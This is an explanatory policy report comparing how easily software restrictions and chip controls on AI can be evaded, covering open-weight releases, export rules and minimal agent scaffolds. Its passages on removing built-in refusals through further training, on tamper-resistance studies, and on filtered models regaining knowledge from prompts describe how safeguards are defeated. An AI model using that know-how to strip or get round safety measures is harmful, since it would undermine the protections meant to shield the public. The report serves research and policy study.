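# Why software restrictions on AI are considered easy to evade and hardware controls harder

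## What do software restrictions and hardware controls each act on?

Governments and companies restrict artificial intelligence in two main ways. A software restriction is a rule or technical limit on how people use, reach or deploy an AI model, such as a ban on certain uses, a check on who may send the model requests, or a requirement that a person approve each step it takes. A hardware control is a rule or technical limit on who may obtain the specialised chips that models run on, where those chips may be and what they may run. A common view in AI policy is that software restrictions are easy to evade and hardware controls much harder, because a finished model is a file that can be copied easily, while a chip has to be manufactured and shipped.

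How much easier software restrictions are to evade than hardware controls depends on what each rule acts on, so it helps to follow one model from the chip factory to its user.

### From the chip to the user

The model begins with AI chips, processors specialised for training and running large models. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which costs $40,000, far more than a phone or laptop, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 blog post in favour of chip controls. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design such chips, and only a few factories can produce them. Policy writers call a stage like this a chokepoint because all or nearly all developers must pass through it and few suppliers control it.

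To train an AI model, a developer gathers chips in a data centre or rents them from a cloud company. The size of a training run is measured by its compute, or computing power, which is counted in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Some rules already depend on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties for its developer (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

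Training produces the weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top downloadable models at about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. The developer also has more than one copy, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves others along the way.

A developer can keep a model's weights on company servers and let users send requests through an API, the interface between a user's software and the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or withdraw the model altogether. Once someone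 downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The new holder can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and share the result without the developer's knowledge.

Running a finished model is called inference, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than training did. Barnett says a cluster of only a few chips is enough. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out the case for governing AI through chips, puts the number at perhaps a few dozen. The same paper notes that most of the world's AI compute still goes to inference, because serving millions of people means running many copies at once.

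The model described so far only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a repeated cycle: it chooses an action, software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The ordinary software that runs this cycle and connects the model to tools is called the scaffold. For example, when a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program, the scaffold passes the request to the model, which replies with a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command and returns the error message, the model proposes a change to a file, and the scaffold makes the change. This repeats until the tests pass. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) divides the work in much the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, uses "scaffold" only for the software that gives access to tools and calls the software that runs the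 cycle a "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that the two are not kept separate in practice, so this report uses "scaffold" for both.

At the end of the chain comes an action in the world: an email goes out, a file changes, money moves.

A rule can apply to any of these stages. The stages differ in how many parties must comply and in what someone would need to obtain to break the rule.

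| Stage | What a rule here restricts | Who must obey it | What a violator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Making, selling, moving or operating chips | A few designers and factories, then buyers and data centres | Chips from outside the controlled supply, or remote access to someone else's |
| Training run | Training above a set amount of compute | Developers and the data centres they use | Thousands of chips that no inspector sees |
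| Weights | Publishing or exporting the file | The developer at first, later everyone with a copy | One copy |
| Model on a server | Who may send requests, and for what | The company that runs the server | Access that passes the company's checks, or a different model |
| Downloaded model | What the holder does with it | Every holder | The file and a few chips |
| Scaffold | Running a model as an agent | Anyone who writes or runs such software | A usable model and some programming |
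| Action | The harmful act itself | Everybody | The means to act, and a hope of not getting caught |

Restrictions on models that run on a company's servers were tested in 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person, in the US or abroad, could have access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order came as an unpublished letter, and Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In the same month the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under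 a permissive licence. A similar letter to Z.ai could not have recalled the copies that people had already downloaded.

The Commerce Department based its June order on export-control law, which also limits chip sales abroad, so the legal label is a poor guide to whether a control acts on software or hardware. The order was a software restriction because it acted on access to a server. China's government has since proposed its own export controls on AI models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could cut off open-weight models, though it is not doing so now. Such a rule would act on the weights, and it would have to bind the developer before they are published.

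Hardware controls can apply to the companies that make, buy and use chips. Under Plan A, for example, a joint US–Chinese regime proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the rules on controlled medicines and expects it to be easier to impose, because there are fewer chip factories and they belong to bigger companies.

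### The argument in five steps

The case for acting on chips and not on use runs as follows.

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.
2. The code that makes a model an agent is short, and anyone can write it.
3. So a rule on use must bind everyone who holds the weights.
4. Advanced chips are scarce physical goods, and few firms make them.
5. So controls on chips are harder to evade than rules on use.

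*Keep the Future Human*, an online essay against building human-level general AI, argues in its chapter *How to not build AGI* that software spreads easily, crosses borders trivially and costs almost nothing to reproduce, and that none of this is true of hardware.

Step 3 does not by itself show that a rule on use fails, since laws against fraud also bind everyone and are still considered useful. The argument also needs reasons why the rule would be hard to enforce, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives two. A single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that authorities would find it extremely difficult to locate, and the people running it may be criminals or hostile states, whom legal penalties constrain less. The paper also extends premise 1 to unpublished models, since hackers or insiders could steal the weights.

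Premise 2 is only about the length of the code. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a scaffold is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, so an offender who wants an agent that works well may need more than a short loop.

The weakest step in the argument is from 4 to 5. A scarcity of chips stops people only if they need a lot of them, as they do to train a leading model but not to run one copy of an existing model. Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* distinguishes three cases that the argument tends to treat as one: weights that are already open can't be restricted, training needs an industrial facility that a government can restrict, and inference needs so little hardware that it is hard to restrict at all. If that is right, the conclusion in step 5 is sound for training but doubtful for inference.

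People who make this argument disagree about much else, but its fullest version comes from researchers in compute governance, the study of chips as a lever for AI policy. They hold that chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, and that the chip supply chain is unusually concentrated. Nineteen of them wrote the 2024 paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of it by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, acknowledges that several co-authors work at OpenAI and that readers are right to be suspicious for that reason. The paper makes a more modest claim than the slogan that software restrictions are easy to evade and hardware controls harder. It expects any regime for the most advanced models to include rules on deployment, but argues that these would not protect against the most severe risks without rules on development as well.

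Some opponents of AI regulation also consider hardware restrictions more feasible than software ones. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary in the newsletter From the New World, is hostile to the 2024 paper but calls hardware restrictions "by far the most feasible". The reason is partly legal. Restricting algorithms would mean arresting people for publishing research papers or code, which the newsletter's author thinks no American government could do without violating constitutional rights. This legal obstacle is separate from the technical difficulty of finding violators. The commentary is useful evidence because its author would be happy to find that no control works.

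Others accept premise 1 but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Security Boulevard's *Trying to Control AI is Like Holding Sand*, written during the dispute over Fable, describes AI as software that runs on increasingly available hardware. On that view, premise 4 is weakening too, and societies should invest in resilience. An August 2026 article in Just Security also doubts that old assumptions about where the chokepoints lie should still guide policy.

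The most direct rejection comes from people who would control AI at the point of access. *You Can’t Export-Control the Future*, a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, compares AI to malware rather than uranium and recommends governing it through cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring tools. A second post on the blog, *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), adds that policymakers should drop export controls that miss their aims and recognise how well placed the firms that provide access to models often are.

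The five steps simplify the picture, because not everyone who uses a model with published weights runs their own copy. National Law Review reports that Chinese models account for roughly 61% of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models. The leading Chinese models are free to download, yet these users reach them through an intermediary, and a government can give an intermediary orders. The figure covers only one platform, so it doesn't show how much of the total use of open-weight models goes through intermediaries. Controlling access through intermediaries also doesn't affect people who download a model and run it on their own hardware.

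### What "easy to evade" depends on

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different evaders. A company with assets and a legal department will usually obey a rule that a hobbyist could ignore at home. Astral Codex Ten claims that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users, which is probably too strong, though the pattern is familiar. A lone offender may not obey any rule voluntarily, but has little money and so could get a model file and a few chips but couldn't afford ten thousand. A state can stockpile chips, hide them in military sites, turn inspectors away and ignore another country's law on acceptable use.

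Rules on information can therefore burden domestic and law-abiding actors without deterring foreign or law-breaking ones, a concern raised in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Tony Peng, a reporter quoted by Tech Policy Press, says an American ban on open-weight models would likewise stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad simply downloaded the files. The article responds that opponents of gun control have long made the same argument. The comparison is fair up to a point, but sharing a file, unlike handing over a gun, creates another copy.

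It also matters whether the weights are public. While a model is only on one company's servers, a rule on its use only has to bind that company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it very challenging to prevent the use of a model once its weights are published, and suggests that authorities could avoid the problem by preventing such models from being trained. If a developer shares weights with a small group, Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but would struggle to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Even a developer who deletes a model has no accepted way to prove it to a rival government.

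The difficulty of controlling hardware also depends on whether a government wants to stop anyone from creating a new model or stop people from using one that exists. If a training run takes 10,000 chips and a private copy runs on ten, inspectors trying to prevent use must be able to find clusters a thousand times smaller. Barnett concludes that restraining training is much easier than restraining inference, since containing a dangerous model that already exists would mean monitoring even the small clusters able to run it. A limit on chip sales could keep a company from training the next leading model without stopping a fraudster from running last year's open-weight model as an agent.

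## Can rules on use survive the release of a model's weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control of every downloaded copy. If someone finds a dangerous flaw a month later, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep running it.

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to attack organisations in 14 countries. A company whose model runs only on its own servers can respond to such a report by closing the hackers' accounts and searching its logs for other victims. DeepSeek could do neither if the hackers ran its model on their own machines, because it would have no accounts or logs for that use.

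Others can also build new models from published weights. In June 2026, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, as the online journal Lawfare reported. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen, Rio's model would still exist under another name and in another country.

Some buyers want this permanence. Malaysia is among the countries that describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", according to another article in Lawfare. Customers who relied on Fable lost access to it overnight in June, but nobody can withdraw a file stored on a government's own drive. How much control this gives is doubtful, according to the same article, because the weights are useless without other components that cost far more.

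Once the file is out, licence terms, built-in refusals and export law are what remains to bind the people who hold it.

### Licence terms

A licence lets people copy and use the weights on certain conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on a version of Llama. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. Their paper, from June 2024, described ChatBIT as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta could do little else, since it had no account to suspend and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would probably have achieved nothing.

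The case shows that the licence failed to stop a user who had the model's weights and no reason to fear Meta, but it is weaker evidence of harm. The paper did not report whether the army had put ChatBIT into service, and Meta called one outdated version of Llama irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Chinese developers have since published much stronger models than that version, so a Chinese military laboratory no longer needs Meta's.

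A licence can deter users who have reason to fear a lawsuit. The Llama licence, for example, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Companies of that size are few and easy to identify, and they have assets that a court can seize, so Meta can expect them to ask.

Some developers no longer try to restrict use. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Using GLM-5.2 for fraud is still a crime, but the licence does not prohibit it.

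### Built-in refusals

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, and this training remains when the model is published. But anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the main concern. So refusals probably still prevent some casual misuse. Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it looks, though, because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with people who couldn't do it themselves.

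Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces tests of how well safeguards withstand later modification, cites several studies in which even harmless further training destabilised them. A company that adapts an open-weight model to answer questions about insurance could therefore end up with a less cautious model. Developers often test safety only on the original version, which makes the safeguards look sturdier than they are in practice.

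*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one technical report on a leading open-weight model that included tests of deliberate tampering. That report covered gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker before the release by training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model still scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it added at most a little to what people could already do in biology.

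Wallace and colleagues measured what a hostile user could do without the model's refusals instead of relying on the refusals to last. This was a sensible precaution, but the result describes only what was possible at the time. Training methods and tools improve after a release, and OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss if a later test gives a worse result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that developers also cannot test every form of tampering in advance, because doing so would take too much computation.

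### Safeguards that resist later training

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Researchers first tried to make this safeguard harder to undo, with disappointing results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues showed that published defences could fail under small changes to the test, and warned that such defences can easily seem more durable than they are.

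A more promising approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. They first used an automated filter on the training data for some of the models, to remove text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text the filter had removed, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. They performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks, and the filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

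In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English Wikipedia so that its biology knowledge collected in one part of the weights, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a standard method had removed it from a finished model.

These improvements weaken the claim that no safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights. But defeating a safeguard can become ten times more expensive and still be cheap. Even where a model resists thousands of steps of further training, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about one two-thousandth as much text as the models' original training. An attack would cost more on the largest open-weight models, which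 have hundreds of times as many parameters, and the attacker would also have to find the dangerous text. A well-funded group could probably pay for the training and find the text.

Filtering also fails if the user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or a search tool fetched it. This is a serious gap for agents, which look things up as they work.

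Some dangerous abilities are also harder to filter than others. A developer can separate much of the biology of weapons from the rest of biology. Hacking is harder to isolate because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming and network defense, and fraud requires little more than fluent writing. Chinese developers are still trying to limit hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced those of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing dangerous material from the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method eliminates the risk.

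Only the developer can filter a model's training data, and it has to do so before release. If one leading developer filters its data and a rival doesn't, people who want a dangerous ability will download the rival's model.

### Export law and the published file

Export controls usually work by requiring a known exporter to get a licence before sending something to a known recipient. That can work for weights on a company's servers, since the company is the only exporter. Once the weights are published, anyone can export them, and people outside the country where the model was made can copy them from each other. A government could order a hosting site such as Hugging Face to take a model down, which would inconvenience casual users, but copies on private drives and foreign servers would remain. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they are applied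 at the right chokepoints, which must either come before publication or involve something other than the file.

The United States has written one general export control on model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which added the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to its export control list as ECCN 4E091. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the entry excluded open-weight models and closed-weight models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A companion rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

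So a company that wanted to send its most powerful closed model to a foreign partner might have needed a licence, while a company that gave the same weights to the whole world did not. It is hard to see what a licence for publication could have required, even though the exemption looks absurd if the aim is to keep capabilities away from rivals. A second article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted access, which would destroy "the core of open access". In effect, the bureau's only alternative to leaving open release alone was to ban it above the threshold.

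The Trump administration said in 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 rescinded it and removed ECCN 4E091, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule added new licence requirements for chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. The administration had already promised to undo the Biden-era policy, and five months before the rule took effect it had used export law against Fable and Mythos, so the change may not reflect an official judgment that governments can control chips but not weights.

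### Washington and Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best American models in several areas. American officials then considered how to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Uko (2026) observed in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

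American officials mostly discussed measures aimed at the companies that make or host Chinese models. These included sanctions, a trade blacklist for the models' makers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House had also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures, according to Axios reporting in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*.

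All of these measures act on companies that a regulator can find. The Entity List, a trade blacklist, mainly limits what others may send to a listed company, so it would restrict Moonshot's supplies more than it would hinder Americans from downloading Kimi K3. Liability for hosting would matter more, because many customers would rather rent access to an open-weight model than run it themselves.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would rely on vague warnings and legal risk, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. He wrote that a little risk would make every regulated company back off, but that too much would scare the large cloud companies away from offering Chinese models, and startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". If Ball is right, even a rule that applies only to intermediaries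 has to be mild, because users who lose a reputable intermediary can find a worse one or run the model themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on grounds of national security, according to the New York Times. But executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued that open models speed up innovation and help people defend against cyberattacks. Each side's position fits its business. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute "a cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. By October 15 it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List in response to the dispute, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

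Part of Washington's difficulty was that the developers it wanted to restrain were in China, where it had no power to stop them from publishing. The Chinese government can stop them.

### China's draft of October 2026

On October 16, 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three tests:

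- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model ranks in the global top ten.

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) compared these tests with the models Chinese companies had released. No Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by October 20, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Four had reached two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could avoid this second test by making models slightly smaller. That would become harder if Alibaba carries out its plan, reported in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), to build models with five to ten trillion parameters.

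The top-ten test is the hardest to avoid and also the hardest to apply. The draft names no ranking body, and a model can qualify on performance, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. Rankings often differ, so a developer might not know whether it needed a licence until it asked the ministry. This gives officials a good deal of discretion.

The draft is narrower than the thresholds suggest. It would exempt technology already in the public domain, for example through open release or an academic paper. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the commerce ministry also said that the controls would not cover offering a restricted model through an API, an app or an online software service, but would cover deploying it on infrastructure abroad. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China.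 A foreign customer who sends requests to a server in China receives answers but not the weights. In June the US government had taken the opposite view, treating a foreigner's access to Fable as an export.

There are exceptions for services too. The draft would prohibit exporting large models as services if developers had trained them on China's "core data", and would require a licence if they had trained them on "important data", which covers information whose leak might endanger national security or social stability.

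Future open releases would need a licence if they met one of the tests, but the ministry promised to grant it automatically, almost as soon as a developer filed the paperwork. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they export anything on the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases by October 22, according to a state media account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. On this evidence, open release would continue in China under the draft, but the government would know in advance what developers were about to publish and would have a legal means to refuse if it changed its policy.

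The exemption for published technology also gives developers a reason to hurry. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a large model nearly ready could escape the rules by publishing it before they become final. Any announced limit on open release has this weakness, because companies can release their models before it takes effect and nobody can undo the release.

The public consultation closed on November 15. On December 1, the law firm Yulchon wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) that the ministries would settle the final scope after the consultation. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). In early December, then, Chinese developers were subject to the registration requirement, while the expanded controls remained a draft.

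### The last release and the next one

A state can stop its own companies from publishing new models, but it cannot recall models they have already published. China's draft is consistent with this limit, as it would require licenses for new exports and exempt what is already public. The US government had no authority over the published copies of Kimi K3 or the company that would make Kimi K4. Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese regime, also focuses on future releases and would ban new open-weight models.

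Companies may withhold a new model's weights before any law requires them to. In November, Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen had for years been among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world. Ding and Anderson connect this to the government's proposal. That motive is difficult to separate from a commercial one, since a company that keeps its best model on its own servers can also charge for every use. Foreign users now depend on Alibaba's servers for the full version of the new Qwen, while the earlier downloadable versions remain available.

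The value of stopping the next release depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If the lag is long, rules on use can work for some time while a dangerous ability exists only on company servers. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about one year in November 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025, though some of the change may come from differences in how it measured the lag. Neither estimate includes 2026 models, but Kimi K3's results suggest that the lag was still short in July, at least in some areas.

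Public comparisons of open-weight and closed models cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations for defensive security work, so the gap between the best open-weight model and the best existing model may be larger than public rankings suggest. Open-weight models can also lag further behind on a particular dangerous skill than on public benchmarks, especially if developers have deliberately removed that skill.

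The lag may now be growing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters's anonymous sources attributed the delays partly to American companies' defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and partly to new American limits on remote access to chips. Both measures act before the new model's weights exist. If the estimates are right, they will have delayed the release of stronger downloadable Chinese models by several months.

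## How much code does it take to turn a model into an agent?

The cycle in which a scaffold runs a model as an agent fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, goal]
repeat until the goal is met or the budget runs out:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    add reply to history
    result = run_command(reply)
    add result to history
```

The history starts with the user's request and instructions such as "answer with one command at a time". Each round adds the model's command and its output. A model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold sends the full history each time, and the model bases its next command on all of it.

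The code is short because other software does the hard parts. The model generates the commands, and the scaffold needs one line to call it. The scaffold passes the commands to a shell, the text interface programmers use to control computers, which can already change files, install programs and contact other machines. If the fifth line waited for the user's next message instead of running a command, the same program would be an ordinary chatbot.

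In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an advanced AI might be safer as a "tool" that works out options and leaves people to act on them, much as Google Maps proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people would want to turn tools into agents because agents would be more useful. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set itself subtasks and work through them in a loop. It often repeated steps without making progress. AutoGPT supported Branwen's prediction, but it also showed that a loop doesn't make a model good at long tasks.

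### One hundred lines and a shell

Models have since become much better at long tasks, and the best evidence that they don't need an elaborate scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, which researchers from Princeton and Stanford released in July 2025. The project's page, *Mini SWE Agent*, puts its core at about 100 lines of Python, plus a bit more to connect it to a model and a computer. The agent's only tool is a shell. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains that the original version extracted the command from the model's ordinary text, so it could work even with a model that had no built-in support for tools.

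The usual test for such agents is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then changes the code to fix it. Automated tests check whether the change works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen the problems, but Epoch still estimates that 5–10% contain errors and now labels the benchmark "flawed".

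SourcePulse's *mini-swe-agent by SWE-agent* reports that mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of the problems with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported a little over 70% with its own scaffold. The project's page later listed 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI, which runs its own tests, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 82%.

The same research group had built a more elaborate scaffold, SWE-agent, in 2024, which gave the model special commands for viewing and editing files. According to its project page, *SWE agent*, it solved 12.29% of the full benchmark, the best result at the time. The full benchmark is a larger and different set of problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the group concluded that better models had made much of its earlier work on special tools unnecessary.

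SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models because the scaffold is so simple that differences in scores come mostly from the models. But results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold may not be comparable, according to SWE-bench, because version 2 changed how the model issues its commands.

### Small scaffolds against large ones

The 2025 comparison was between one team's score and a company's own score. In 2026, several groups ran the same models in different scaffolds under similar conditions.

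In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. They also repeated many of the runs, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same problems twice. Across the four models tested on the larger set of about 445 problems, solve rates in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds typically changed 13% of the results, as did rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed 26%.

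*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 longer problems. The table gives the share each model solved in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, another fairly small scaffold.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best on the same problems, solving 99.4%. So a downloadable model in a free scaffold with a 100-line core came within two percentage points of a leading commercial product. The gap was wider on the 51 hardest problems, where Kimi K3 solved 88.2% and Opus 5 solved 98.0%.

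Some combinations of model and scaffold work much worse than others. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code but 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in all four scaffolds. On *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, two models scored 8 to 9 points below their own averages when they ran in Claude Code.

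Liu and Han found similar exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the 45 hardest problems. They found that the Qwen deficit was likely due to a small piece of code that OpenCode lacked. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. They also cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

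A capable model can therefore do badly in a scaffold that doesn't suit it, but adding code doesn't guarantee a better fit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three fuller scaffolds on chains of coding requests, using four models. The fuller scaffold did significantly worse in five of the twelve comparisons and significantly better in none. According to *Harness-Bench* (2026), stronger models depend less on the scaffold, although the share of tasks that the best model fully completed still varied by 9 percentage points across seven scaffolds.

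These exceptions are more a nuisance than an obstacle for someone trying to evade a rule on agents, because several good scaffolds are free and a user can try each one. The choice of scaffold may matter more for how much computation the agent needs. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens as others per problem solved. A person running a model privately with a less efficient scaffold would need correspondingly more time on the chips.

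### Why so little code is enough

AutoGPT's loop was much like today's loops, but its model was weaker. Developers now train models for agentic work by having them attempt long tasks with tools and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The weights store the resulting ability to plan a task, notice an error and try something else, and the scaffold only gives the model a way to use that ability.

Training can also replace some of the code in a scaffold. A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once, so scaffolds such as Claude Code automatically condense the history. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested OpenAI models in Codex and reports that OpenAI trained them to summarise the session when they reach this limit and then continue working.

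Liu and Han tested how much Claude Opus 5 needed the tools in Claude Code. They removed the file-editing tools in one test and the shell in another. Each time, the model's score on the 45 hardest problems stayed within one problem of its original score, apparently because the model found other ways to do the same work.

Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. This might partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so badly in Codex. It would do little to restrict the use of an open-weight model, though, since anyone with the weights can use the scaffold it came with or train it further for a different one.

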